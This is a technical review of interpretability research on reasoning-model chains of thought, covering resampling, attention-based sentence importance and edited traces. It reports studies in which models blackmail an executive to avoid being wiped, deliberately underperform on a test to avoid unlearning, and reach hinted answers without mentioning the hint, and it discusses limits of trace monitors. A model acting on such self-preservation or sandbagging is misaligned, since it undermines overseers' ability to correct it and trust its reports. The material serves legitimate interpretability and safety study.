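Counterfactual importance suffers less from this problem because it compares rollouts that start one sentence apart and have about the same amount of work left. But it also doesn't compare the trace with a fresh attempt. Sentence 13 in the base-16 problem scored so highly partly because the seven sentences before it had misled the model, and a fresh attempt might never have needed the correction.

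### Other models and hidden traces

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same ten problems and again found that planning and uncertainty management sentences scored highest. This supports the earlier result, but DeepSeek trained both models on text written by DeepSeek R1, so they may share its reasoning patterns. Macar and colleagues later used the same formula as a baseline and added a measure for ideas that return after researchers remove them.

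Evidence from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is less direct. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the model's guesses at intermediate steps on MATH problems. The guesses varied up to a certain point, after which almost all matched the final answer. This fits the decision to leave out sentences that come after a model has settled on an answer, but it doesn't show which types of sentence matter before then. The results on sentence types may not carry over to much larger models or to tasks other than mathematics.

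Outside researchers can't run this test on many commercial models, because resampling requires the full reasoning trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. They can't resample if the provider hides the trace or shows only a summary, or if the service won't accept a partly written trace as a starting point. They can still ask the same question many times and record how the answers vary, but they can't attribute the variation to a particular sentence. The provider can run the experiment on its own model, but outside researchers have to use models with public weights.

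## Repeated ideas, edited text and unstated influences

Resampling a sentence once can mislead researchers about what caused an answer. The model may write the same idea again later, in which case removing it once changes little. If researchers write the replacement themselves, it may affect the model differently from text the model would have written. Some influences, such as a hint in the prompt, may never appear in the trace. Macar and colleagues developed a form of resampling for each of these problems.

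### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance requires the replacement sentence to differ in meaning from the original, but it doesn't account for whether the idea returns later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step, or replacing it with filler, revealed little about the step's role, because the model could still reach the right answer from other steps. A low score may therefore mean that a step is unimportant or that the model soon makes up for its absence.

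Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the trace at that later sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

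The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea came back. A long continuation contains more sentences that could match by chance, so the same sentence would probably score higher near the start of a trace than near the end.

Counterfactual++ importance uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns. If S is the original sentence at position i, T_j is the sentence at position j in the new text and A is the outcome, then

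counterfactual++ importance = D_KL[ p(A | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | S) ]

Suppose a model blackmails someone in 90% of rollouts that keep a sentence stating the plan to do so. When the sentence is removed, the plan reappears in 80% of rollouts. The model blackmails in 90% of the rollouts where the plan reappears and 10% of those where it doesn't. The overall rate without the sentence is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which gives a score of about 0.10 nats. Using only the rollouts where the plan never reappears gives a score of about 1.76 nats.

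The larger figure reflects more than the effect of the plan. A model that has decided to accept shutdown has no reason to write a threat, so the decision may have caused the plan's absence, rather than the reverse. Also, if the original sentence states the threat, a rollout that contains nothing similar could hardly end in blackmail.

### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on AI systems that act against their employers. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. At 4:53 pm, Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, will wipe it at 5 pm. It also reads that Johnson is having an affair.

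The study covered four reasoning models with public weights: two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the function of each sentence and sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

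Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If about half of the rollouts would otherwise end in blackmail, these scores correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side and two possible outcomes, chance alone would typically produce a score of 0.01 nats, so these scores amount to no detectable effect.

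Planning sentences scored higher than other types only on the stricter measure. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence. Some of the difference may arise because never writing a threat is nearly the same as never making one.

The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can easily blackmail someone without mentioning its survival. The labelling rules should have raised the score, since the self-preservation category included plans that emphasised survival. Inserting sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

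### A stated motive and the real one

Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are closer to "post-hoc rationalizations" than to causes. The evidence shows that the sentences made little difference, but removing sentences can't show that the model acted for some other reason, which the word "rationalizations" implies.

Someone who says "I'm hungry" on the way to the kitchen would have gone there without saying it, but hunger is still the reason. In the blackmail scenario, the prompt for every rollout includes a statement that the model will be wiped and a request to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". If the threat of being wiped acts through the model's internal activations to make it more likely to blackmail Kyle, a sentence about survival could accurately report that influence without adding to it.

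In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Macar and colleagues state that the sentences "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they describe a null finding and say that the results aren't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

A better test of the motive would change the situation, for example by removing the planned wipe but leaving the affair. *Why Did My Model Do That?* used this approach to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that high-scoring models would not be deployed and would lose their knowledge of arithmetic. The investigators made changes meant only to clarify what the user wanted, such as adding a note to a log of edits saying that models shouldn't see the deployment thresholds. The sandbagging stopped, and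 the investigators concluded that the models had probably thought the user wanted a low score.

A researcher behind an earlier study of o3 disagreed. He argued that some combination of changes will almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, and that o3 had sandbagged when the consequences concerned deployment or unlearning but not when they were unrelated to either. The investigators remained confident about R1 but conceded that their evidence on o3 was "far from conclusive". Changing the situation tests a motive more directly than removing a sentence does, but a single change can affect more than the motive it targets.

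Asking a model about its motives is no substitute for examining its behaviour. In a whistleblowing scenario in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the model endorsed many motives at once, which was less informative than what it did. It disclosed the information to the company's board in 88% of runs, but to a regulator in only 23% and to landlords in 11%. A purely ethical motive would probably have produced more even rates.

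### Sentences the model would not have written

Many experiments edit a trace directly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an influential early study, Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to chains of thought or paraphrased them, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. Researchers still use such methods. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes deleting a model's whole analysis of its chosen move in a two-player game, then joining the remaining text. The edited trace may be off-policy, meaning that the model would never have written it.

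Macar and colleagues made on-policy edits by sampling a batch of possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or ethical concern. They compared these edits with three kinds of off-policy insertion: handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's traces, and sentences from the same model's other traces. They measured the rates of blackmail and of whistleblowing in a similar scenario.

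Off-policy insertions mostly had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers tested the five most important positions in each trace, but found a similar pattern at random positions.

They also classified the immediate effect of each insertion, using only the 128 characters on either side of it. The model might continue as if nothing had been inserted, acknowledge the sentence without changing its plan, or shift its plan. The table covers the first and last of these outcomes and includes results from a separate test on MATH problems.

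| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
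| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But it shifted its plan only slightly more often in response to them, so these local effects don't explain the much larger gap in final outcomes. On MATH problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On-policy edits may therefore have an advantage only on certain tasks.

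The local labels also depend on which continuation happens to be sampled. In one trace, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled insertion was "However, that's speculative." From the same text and insertion, the model turned to another email in one continuation, which counted as no effect, and proposed writing to the board instead in another, which counted as a plan shift.

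The model's input doesn't record who wrote a sentence, so a handwritten sentence that matched a resampled one word for word, at the same point in the same trace, would lead to the same distribution of continuations. The difference in effect must therefore come from the words and how well they fit. "However, that's speculative" challenges a particular idea, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. A test by Macar and colleagues supports this explanation. They had an AI agent use the model's token probabilities to try to write more likely insertions, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences.

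In a talk about the work, Macar and colleagues said that models might dismiss off-policy text as "not me" or "not relevant". Newer evidence favours "not relevant". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even when warned that someone might have altered their traces, the models usually detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often no better than chance when half the trace was missing. They were about as good at detecting changes in another model's trace as in their own.

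Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had been altered and asked which one. On one set of exam questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. The models found paraphrased or deleted steps less than 10% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about why models ignore edits, since a model might correct for a strange sentence without being able to report it.

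An edit can also have a large effect without changing the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, random characters and unrelated text into the traces of nine open models. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", but the insertions could more than triple the length of a trace. Paraphrasing a trace removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote less and made more mistakes. The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models may have recovered partly because the problems were easy.

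Off-policy edits can also change behaviour greatly. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong object, replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning about the right object restored 47.8 percentage points of the success it had lost. Because the edit replaced the entire chain of reasoning, the model probably had little chance to correct it.

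On-policy edits are better for finding out how a model's own sentences affect its decisions, but they can only test sentences the model writes often enough to sample. A developer who plans to insert a fixed warning into every trace needs to know that warning's effect, even if the model would never write it.

### Influences that never appear in the text

Traces can leave out what influenced an answer even when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible argument.

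Macar and colleagues traced a hint's influence using MMLU questions and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 100 times per question with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

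They then moved part of each trace to a prompt without the hint, a method they call transplant resampling. They gave the model the plain question followed by the first sentence of the trace and generated 100 rollouts, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The hint can affect these rollouts only through the transplanted text, so the method isolates the part of its effect that, in the terms of mediation analysis, the text mediates.

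The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, and rarely jumped at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases accumulate. In the traces as a whole, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

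However, the gradual rise may be weak evidence about hints. The researchers had selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a trace leading to any answer should make that answer more likely as more of it is included. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* tested this with two smaller models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the full hinted traces raised the chance of the hinted answer by 63 percentage points, and correct traces written without a hint raised the chance of the correct answer by 57. In Qwen3-1.7B, both figures were about 47.

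The post has not had the scrutiny of a published paper, and it used different models from the one in the original study. It also reports that the 47 problems in the original's released data contained only 38 distinct questions. Its results still suggest that the original finding would be more convincing with a control that transplants traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves looked the same, the gradual rise would be a general property of traces.

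The drop in the use of "Wait" is more specific to hints, but it doesn't show that reconsidering less often caused the wrong answers. In the replacement model for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the features that produce such words had little effect on average accuracy.

If the nudging account is right, sentence-level methods could miss a hint's effect even though all of it ran through the text. Suppose a hint raises the chance of an answer by 1.5 percentage points at each of 40 sentences, for a total of 60 points. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a single step can be about 7 points, so no sentence would stand out. Comparing traces written with and without the hint would reveal the effect, but researchers would have to suspect the hint already to know to compare them. In the cosine problem, by contrast, an attribution graph showed Claude 3.5 Haiku inventing a particular number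 to fit the user's answer.

Monitors that look for a single false statement would also have difficulty. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the 2025 post that introduced the idea, argues that reading traces is still useful because nudging could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming. This is plausible when a plan needs many written steps, but less reassuring for a simple choice, such as whom to hire, where a small bias is enough.

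For models released in 2026, the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. The robot study shows that written reasoning can still strongly affect what a model does. Napa and colleagues found that models were poor at detecting edits to their traces, which suggests that researchers can still edit the traces of most open models undetected. Neither result shows that a trace includes everything that influenced the answer. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models, whose interfaces don't accept a partly written trace. In their March 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues warned that the opportunity to interpret models through their written reasoning "may close soon".

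### Pooling many traces

When an influence is small and spread out, researchers can look for it across many traces instead of sampling heavily from one. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each prompt combined a résumé with one of four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and on average 46.3% of the answers favoured an interview.

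They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, but only one rollout from each sentence. They then made names and pronouns neutral and grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning. A cluster's effect is the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions from just before its sentences to just after. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but if a cluster had one sentence in each of a résumé's 2,000 traces, the standard error of its estimated effect would be at most about 1.6 percentage points.

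Sentences such as "But the question is whether to interview" were among the most favourable for all eight résumés, raising the "yes" rate by 1.2 to 7.5 points. The model may apply a lower standard after these sentences because the decision is only about whom to interview. Irrelevant information could count against a candidate. For one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

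Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified often encouraged a "no", but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four résumés. Its effects there, 1.0 to 1.3 points, are small enough that they could be noise.

Resampling also distinguishes sentences that influence a decision from those that only correlate with it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has settled the decision.

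The researchers then compared Black female names with White male names. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black female candidates tended to favour an interview, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That estimate doesn't come from resampling, and it would be too high if some clusters contained sentences that nearly stated the decision. Still, the study shows how researchers can find a bias from patterns across many traces when no single trace mentions it.

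*Global CoT Analysis* pools traces to map the different ways a model approaches one question. It generates about 1,000 traces per prompt, splits them into short steps and groups steps with the same meaning. The groups are the nodes of a graph, and each trace is a path through it. The graphs take up about 35 times less space than the original traces.

To test whether the graphs had kept useful information, the researchers took about 100 partial traces for each prompt, resampled each one 150 times, and tried to predict the share of correct answers from the graph. Across six puzzles, predictions from the graph were the most accurate on average, but only about as accurate as those from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, when it could read 20 full traces. None of the methods was very accurate, and several did worse than always guessing 50%. The traces were also short, averaging 316 tokens, which made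 them easy to compress.

A coarser version of the method labels the model's strategy at each point. In many traces for the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, the model switched several times between converting to decimal and counting binary digits in order to check its result. Because the model often returns to a strategy, a sentence that introduces one may have a smaller lasting effect than its counterfactual importance suggests.

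The links in these graphs show which steps tend to follow one another, and steps can do so without one causing the next.

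## Attention between sentences as a measure of importance

Rollouts show what changes when a sentence is missing, but not how later parts of the trace use it. Only attention moves information between positions in a language model, so if a sentence directly influences a distant one, some attention head must attend to it. In June 2025, Bogdan and colleagues reported using attention patterns to look for important sentences, and blocking attention to one sentence at a time to see how predictions changed later in the trace. Neither method needs new rollouts.

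### From token weights to sentence scores

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, or 1,920 heads in all. On a trace of average length, each head produces nearly 9 million attention weights, one for every token and each token before it. Bogdan and colleagues average these weights over sentences. If A(t, u) is the weight that token t puts on an earlier token u, then the head's attention from sentence j to an earlier sentence i is

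M(j, i) = average of A(t, u) over all tokens t in sentence j and u in sentence i

Each column of this matrix shows how much attention one sentence receives from the sentences after it. The sentence's score is the average of its column, counting only sentences at least four further on:

v(i) = average of M(j, i) over all j ≥ i + 4

The gap matters because heads tend to attend to recent text whatever it says.

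A head that spreads its attention evenly gives most sentences similar scores, while a head that keeps returning to a few sentences gives those few much higher scores than the rest. Kurtosis measures how far a set of scores is dominated by such outliers:

kurtosis = average of (v(i) − v̄)⁴ / [average of (v(i) − v̄)²]²

where v̄ is the mean score. If one sentence in 100 scored 1 and the others scored 0, the kurtosis would be 98. With ten such sentences it would be about 8, and with fifty it would be 1. Bogdan and colleagues calculate each head's kurtosis for every trace, average it over the 20 traces, and call the heads with the highest values receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is its v(i) averaged over the top heads, usually the top 16.

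Kurtosis depends on the shape of the score distribution, not on the size of the scores. A head could put 95% of its attention on the first token of the text and still count as a receiver head because of how it distributes the remaining 5%.

Averaging over tokens may also give short sentences higher scores. If a head puts a weight of 0.1 on one token in a sentence and none on the rest, the average is 0.02 for a five-token sentence but 0.004 for a 25-token one. Remarks such as "Wait, is that always the case?" are shorter than many calculations, so length might explain part of the difference between types of sentence.

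### What receiver heads attend to

Bogdan and colleagues checked whether the same heads stand out on different problems by calculating each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67 across heads, so whether a head is a receiver head is fairly stable, though the ranking varies from trace to trace.

Receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Within a trace, the scores from pairs of the top 16 heads correlated at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. This shared agreement could come from something that affects all heads, such as a sentence's position or length.

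Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and very little to calculations. This largely matches the resampling results, except that self-checking had low counterfactual importance. Later text may refer back to a check even if the check rarely changes the answer.

Position affects the scores in two opposite ways. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must divide its attention among more sentences as the trace grows, which lowers the scores of late sentences. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, two broadcasting sentences each receive 50% of the attention from sentences 21 to 29, but ten broadcasting sentences each receive 10% of the attention from sentences 101 to 109. But every sentence after a late sentence is fairly close to it, which raises the late sentence's score. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.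 Bogdan and colleagues say that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated their findings, but they correct for position only by leaving out nearby sentences.

They also ran the same traces through the base version of the model, which had no reasoning training. The reasoning model's top 16 heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's did. Reasoning training may therefore have taught the model to concentrate on particular sentences. But they found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

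The Llama model favoured the same three types of sentence. For that comparison, Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads because the differences were more pronounced than with fewer. All six of their statistical tests between favoured and unfavoured types gave p-values of 0.01 or less, but choosing the number of heads by the size of the differences makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Unlike in the Qwen model, receiver heads in the Llama model weren't more common in later layers.

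### Removing receiver heads

A head can attend strongly to a token without taking anything useful from it. The clearest case is the attention sink, where heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text even though it carries no information about the problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that attention patterns help generate hypotheses, but that only interventions can establish which patterns drive behaviour.

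Bogdan and colleagues therefore removed receiver heads and measured the model's accuracy. They chose 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and ran the model 16 times on each with a limit of 16,384 tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
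|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27% of all heads) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. At 512 heads, the gap of 9.6 percentage points had a p-value of 0.02, and the gap was about the same without the responses that never reached an answer. This suggests that receiver heads matter more than others, but a strict correction for testing three group sizes would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

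The control group had to change at 512 heads because more than half of the heads in some late layers were in the receiver group. For those layers, the researchers removed the heads with the lowest kurtosis, a few of which were also in the receiver group. This overlap probably narrowed the gap.

A group of 512 heads is also very different from the 16 that score the sentences. Removing 128 heads, eight times as many as those 16, had no clear effect. One possible reason is that other parts of the network make up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found that when a single head is removed, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies greatly between prompts. Another possible reason, which Bogdan and colleagues suggest, is that a trace of thousands of tokens gives the model many chances to correct its errors.

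The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the method of removal. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. One removes a head's output before the layer's final projection, the step that mixes the heads together. The other, which the study calls naive, intervenes after that step. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057). Bogdan and colleagues don't say in their description which method they used.

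Removing a head stops everything it does, so even a clear fall in accuracy would show only that the head matters, not that the model needed the particular sentences the head attended to most.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention suppression measures how much one sentence affects later ones. Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the finished trace twice, once normally and once with every later token blocked from attending to sentence i in all layers and heads. At each later token, they compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The effect of sentence i on a later sentence j is the average log divergence over the tokens in j.

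Taking logarithms before averaging favours small changes at many tokens over a large change at one. Suppose blocking a sentence produces a divergence of 0.01 at all ten tokens of one later sentence, and in another later sentence produces 0.001 at nine tokens and 1 at the tenth. The ordinary average is about ten times higher for the second of these later sentences, but the average of the logarithms is higher for the first. The measure could therefore give a low score to a link that affects a single decisive word.

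The method rests on two assumptions, which Bogdan and colleagues state:

- the probabilities at a sentence's tokens capture what the sentence means;
- blocking attention doesn't push the model into abnormal behaviour that distorts the result.

The first can fail because the divergence covers every possible token, including those the model didn't write. Suppose the written token keeps a probability of 0.6, while two alternatives swap probabilities of 0.39 and 0.01. The divergence is about 1.4 nats, even though the written token's probability hasn't changed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* similarly objects that the method measures changes in the predictions at a sentence's position, not the effect on the sentence the model generated.

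The second assumption is doubtful because the model never learned to process text with a sentence blocked. Some of the change in its predictions may come from the blocking itself. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Blocking an irrelevant sentence of similar length and position and comparing the effects would give some idea of how much of the change comes from blocking alone.

Bogdan and colleagues intend the measure to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. It excludes effects through the text, because the text stays fixed, but effects through stored activations can still pass through sentences in between. When the model can't attend to sentence 32, its activations at sentence 46 also change, and those can then affect its activations at sentence 59.

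Blocking one sentence, like deleting a single step, can miss a real dependence if the model has repeated the same result elsewhere. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* can use interventions that remove several sentences at once.

### The links in the base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to the trace about the number of bits in the base-16 number 66666. The sentences that received attention from the top 32 receiver heads tended to start a calculation or state a main conclusion. The team used these sentences to divide the trace into stages, such as setting up the conversion to decimal (sentences 13 to 19), carrying it out (20 to 33) and working out the number of bits (34 to 41).

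They then picked out five links where the suppression effect had a local peak:

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12→43 | Proposes checking the answer of 20 bits | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 43→65 | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 12→66 | Proposes checking the answer of 20 bits | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
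| 32→46 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 32→59 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | "That seems correct." |

They interpret the first three links as a self-correction, in which two conclusions conflict and the model looks for an explanation, and the last two as verification of an earlier calculation. They call the pattern "a tentative CoT circuit".

These readings are plausible, but the matrix doesn't establish them. For example, sentence 12 suggests checking "if there's any leading zero that might affect the bit count". Its link to sentence 66 may exist because the model picked up this idea again there, without the conflict between sentences 19 and 20 playing a part. The suppression score would be the same either way. The 74 sentences before the answer settled form 2,701 pairs, and a reader could probably construct several plausible explanations from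 the strongest of them.

Resampling would be a good check on these links. If sentence 12 led to sentence 66, replacing sentence 12 should make the explanation about leading zeros less common in rollouts. The case study doesn't report this measurement for any of the five links.

None of the links starts at sentence 13, the proposal to convert to decimal that stood out in resampling. The two results are compatible because, once the model has done the conversion, it can use the result in later sentences and has little need to attend to the proposal again.

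### How far the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues present the agreement between their methods as evidence for all of them. They compared the scores within each of the 20 traces and averaged the rank correlations:

| Comparison | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and average resampling effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and average suppression effect on later sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
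| Suppression and resampling, for each pair of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The association is probably not due to chance, because the first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the third in 19. But a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.34 means about 12%.

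In a trace of 144 sentences, we might list the 14 with the highest receiver-head scores and the 14 with the largest resampling effects. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 implies that two or three sentences would be on both lists, compared with one or two by chance. This much agreement can support a claim about averages, such as that planning sentences tend to matter more than calculations, but it is too weak for attention to replace rollouts in deciding whether a particular sentence mattered.

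The low correlations have two possible explanations. The first is noise in the resampling estimates. If only 30% of the variation in those estimates were real and the suppression scores were exact, a true correlation of about 0.37 would appear as 0.20. Researchers could measure the noise by splitting each set of 100 rollouts in half and comparing the results, but Bogdan and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

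The second is that resampling targets total effects while suppression targets direct effects. Their results should therefore differ, and a low correlation doesn't show that either method is wrong. But suppression relies on two assumptions, so Bogdan and colleagues need the comparison to validate it. If a low correlation only reflects the difference in targets, the comparison can't provide much validation.

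The higher correlation at short distances is better evidence, because a sentence has less opportunity to indirectly affect one that comes soon after it. But distance could also produce this result. Both kinds of effect are probably strongest between neighbouring sentences and weaker three or four sentences apart, so the two measures would agree somewhat even if neither showed which of two equally distant sentences mattered more. Comparing only pairs at the same distance would remove this problem.

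In a later abstract, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues still cite the agreement between the methods as a reason to study traces at the level of sentences. They add that causal links between sentences can help predict how difficult a problem is. This is a useful test of the links as a whole, but the predictions could be accurate even if many individual links were wrong.

### From the reasoning to the answer

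After a reasoning model finishes its trace, it usually writes a separate answer for the user. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied how three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters use the trace when writing this answer. They found that answer tokens attend substantially to the reasoning, though less than to earlier parts of the answer.

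The heads that paid the most attention from answer to reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. On many problems, their attention moved forward through the reasoning as the model wrote the answer, often stopping near a "wait" or "alternatively" that followed a complete solution. Some heads in early layers also had high total attention to the reasoning, but only because they spread their attention evenly and the reasoning was long. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that attention moved forward in a similar way on school-level word problems and repeatedly returned to a few steps, such as plans and conclusions.

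Zhang and colleagues also used one of these heads to investigate a mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model should have simplified an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but it wrote "C is 0" in its reasoning and lost the −24. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words. The reasoning-focus head put about five times as much weight as the average head on an earlier remark that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the missing r³ term with the constant.

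That is a reasonable guess, but the heads in this group also attended to the correct −24. Attention alone doesn't show whether the model used the remark or the −24, and the researchers didn't test the guess by blocking attention to the remark.

They did run a causal test on simpler questions. One pair of questions was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They padded the two traces to equal length and gave them the same closing phrases. They then used activation patching to replace the hexagon run's activations at a single token with those from the pentagon run. They measured the effect as the difference between the two answers' logits, scaled so that 0 means no change from the hexagon run and 1 means a full match with the pentagon run.

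Patching the token that stated the answer at the end of the reasoning moved this measure by up to about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but 0.5 is only halfway between the two runs. If "5" led by 4 logits in the pentagon run and trailed by 4 in the hexagon run, the two answers would have equal logits at 0.5.

The effect of patching the reasoning token faded in the middle layers, and at about the same depth, patching the token just before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that attention moves the stated result to the later token in those layers, which are roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. The experiment didn't test individual heads, so other heads might be responsible. Because the patched reasoning token already states the conclusion, the result shows that the model partly copies its conclusion into the answer.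 It provides little evidence about the influence of a plan or calculation hundreds of sentences earlier.

### Later tests

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used kurtosis to find receiver heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and again found that many of the sentences these heads attended to most involved planning or reflection. The finding extends the pattern to another model in the same family, but this analysis doesn't test whether those sentences affected the outcome.

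A small experiment in the blog post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* removed receiver heads and recalculated counterfactual importance. The post reports that the importance of planning sentences doubled and that of calculations fell, but it found no significant effect for Qwen3-14B. The calculation used one problem and 12 rollouts. If six rollouts kept a similar sentence and six didn't, chance alone would typically produce a score of roughly 0.17 nats, so these results can't show whether removing receiver heads changes counterfactual importance.

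*ATTNPO* (2026) provides stronger evidence that some heads can identify useful steps. For pairs of reasoning steps, one essential and one redundant, it measured how often each head gave the essential step more attention while the model wrote its final solution. Most heads did no better than chance, but a few in the middle and late layers did well. The researchers then used the best head to score the steps in traces that had reached the right answer on AIME24, a set of competition problems. They deleted 30% of the steps and had the model write the solution again. Deleting the lowest-scoring steps had little effect, while deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

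Some of the highest-scoring steps may have mattered because they stated the result, which the model could copy. The researchers also chose the head because it separated essential from redundant steps well, not because of its kurtosis. Testing receiver heads the same way would show whether concentrated attention is a good way to find such heads without labelled steps.

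## Attribution over a whole trace without new samples

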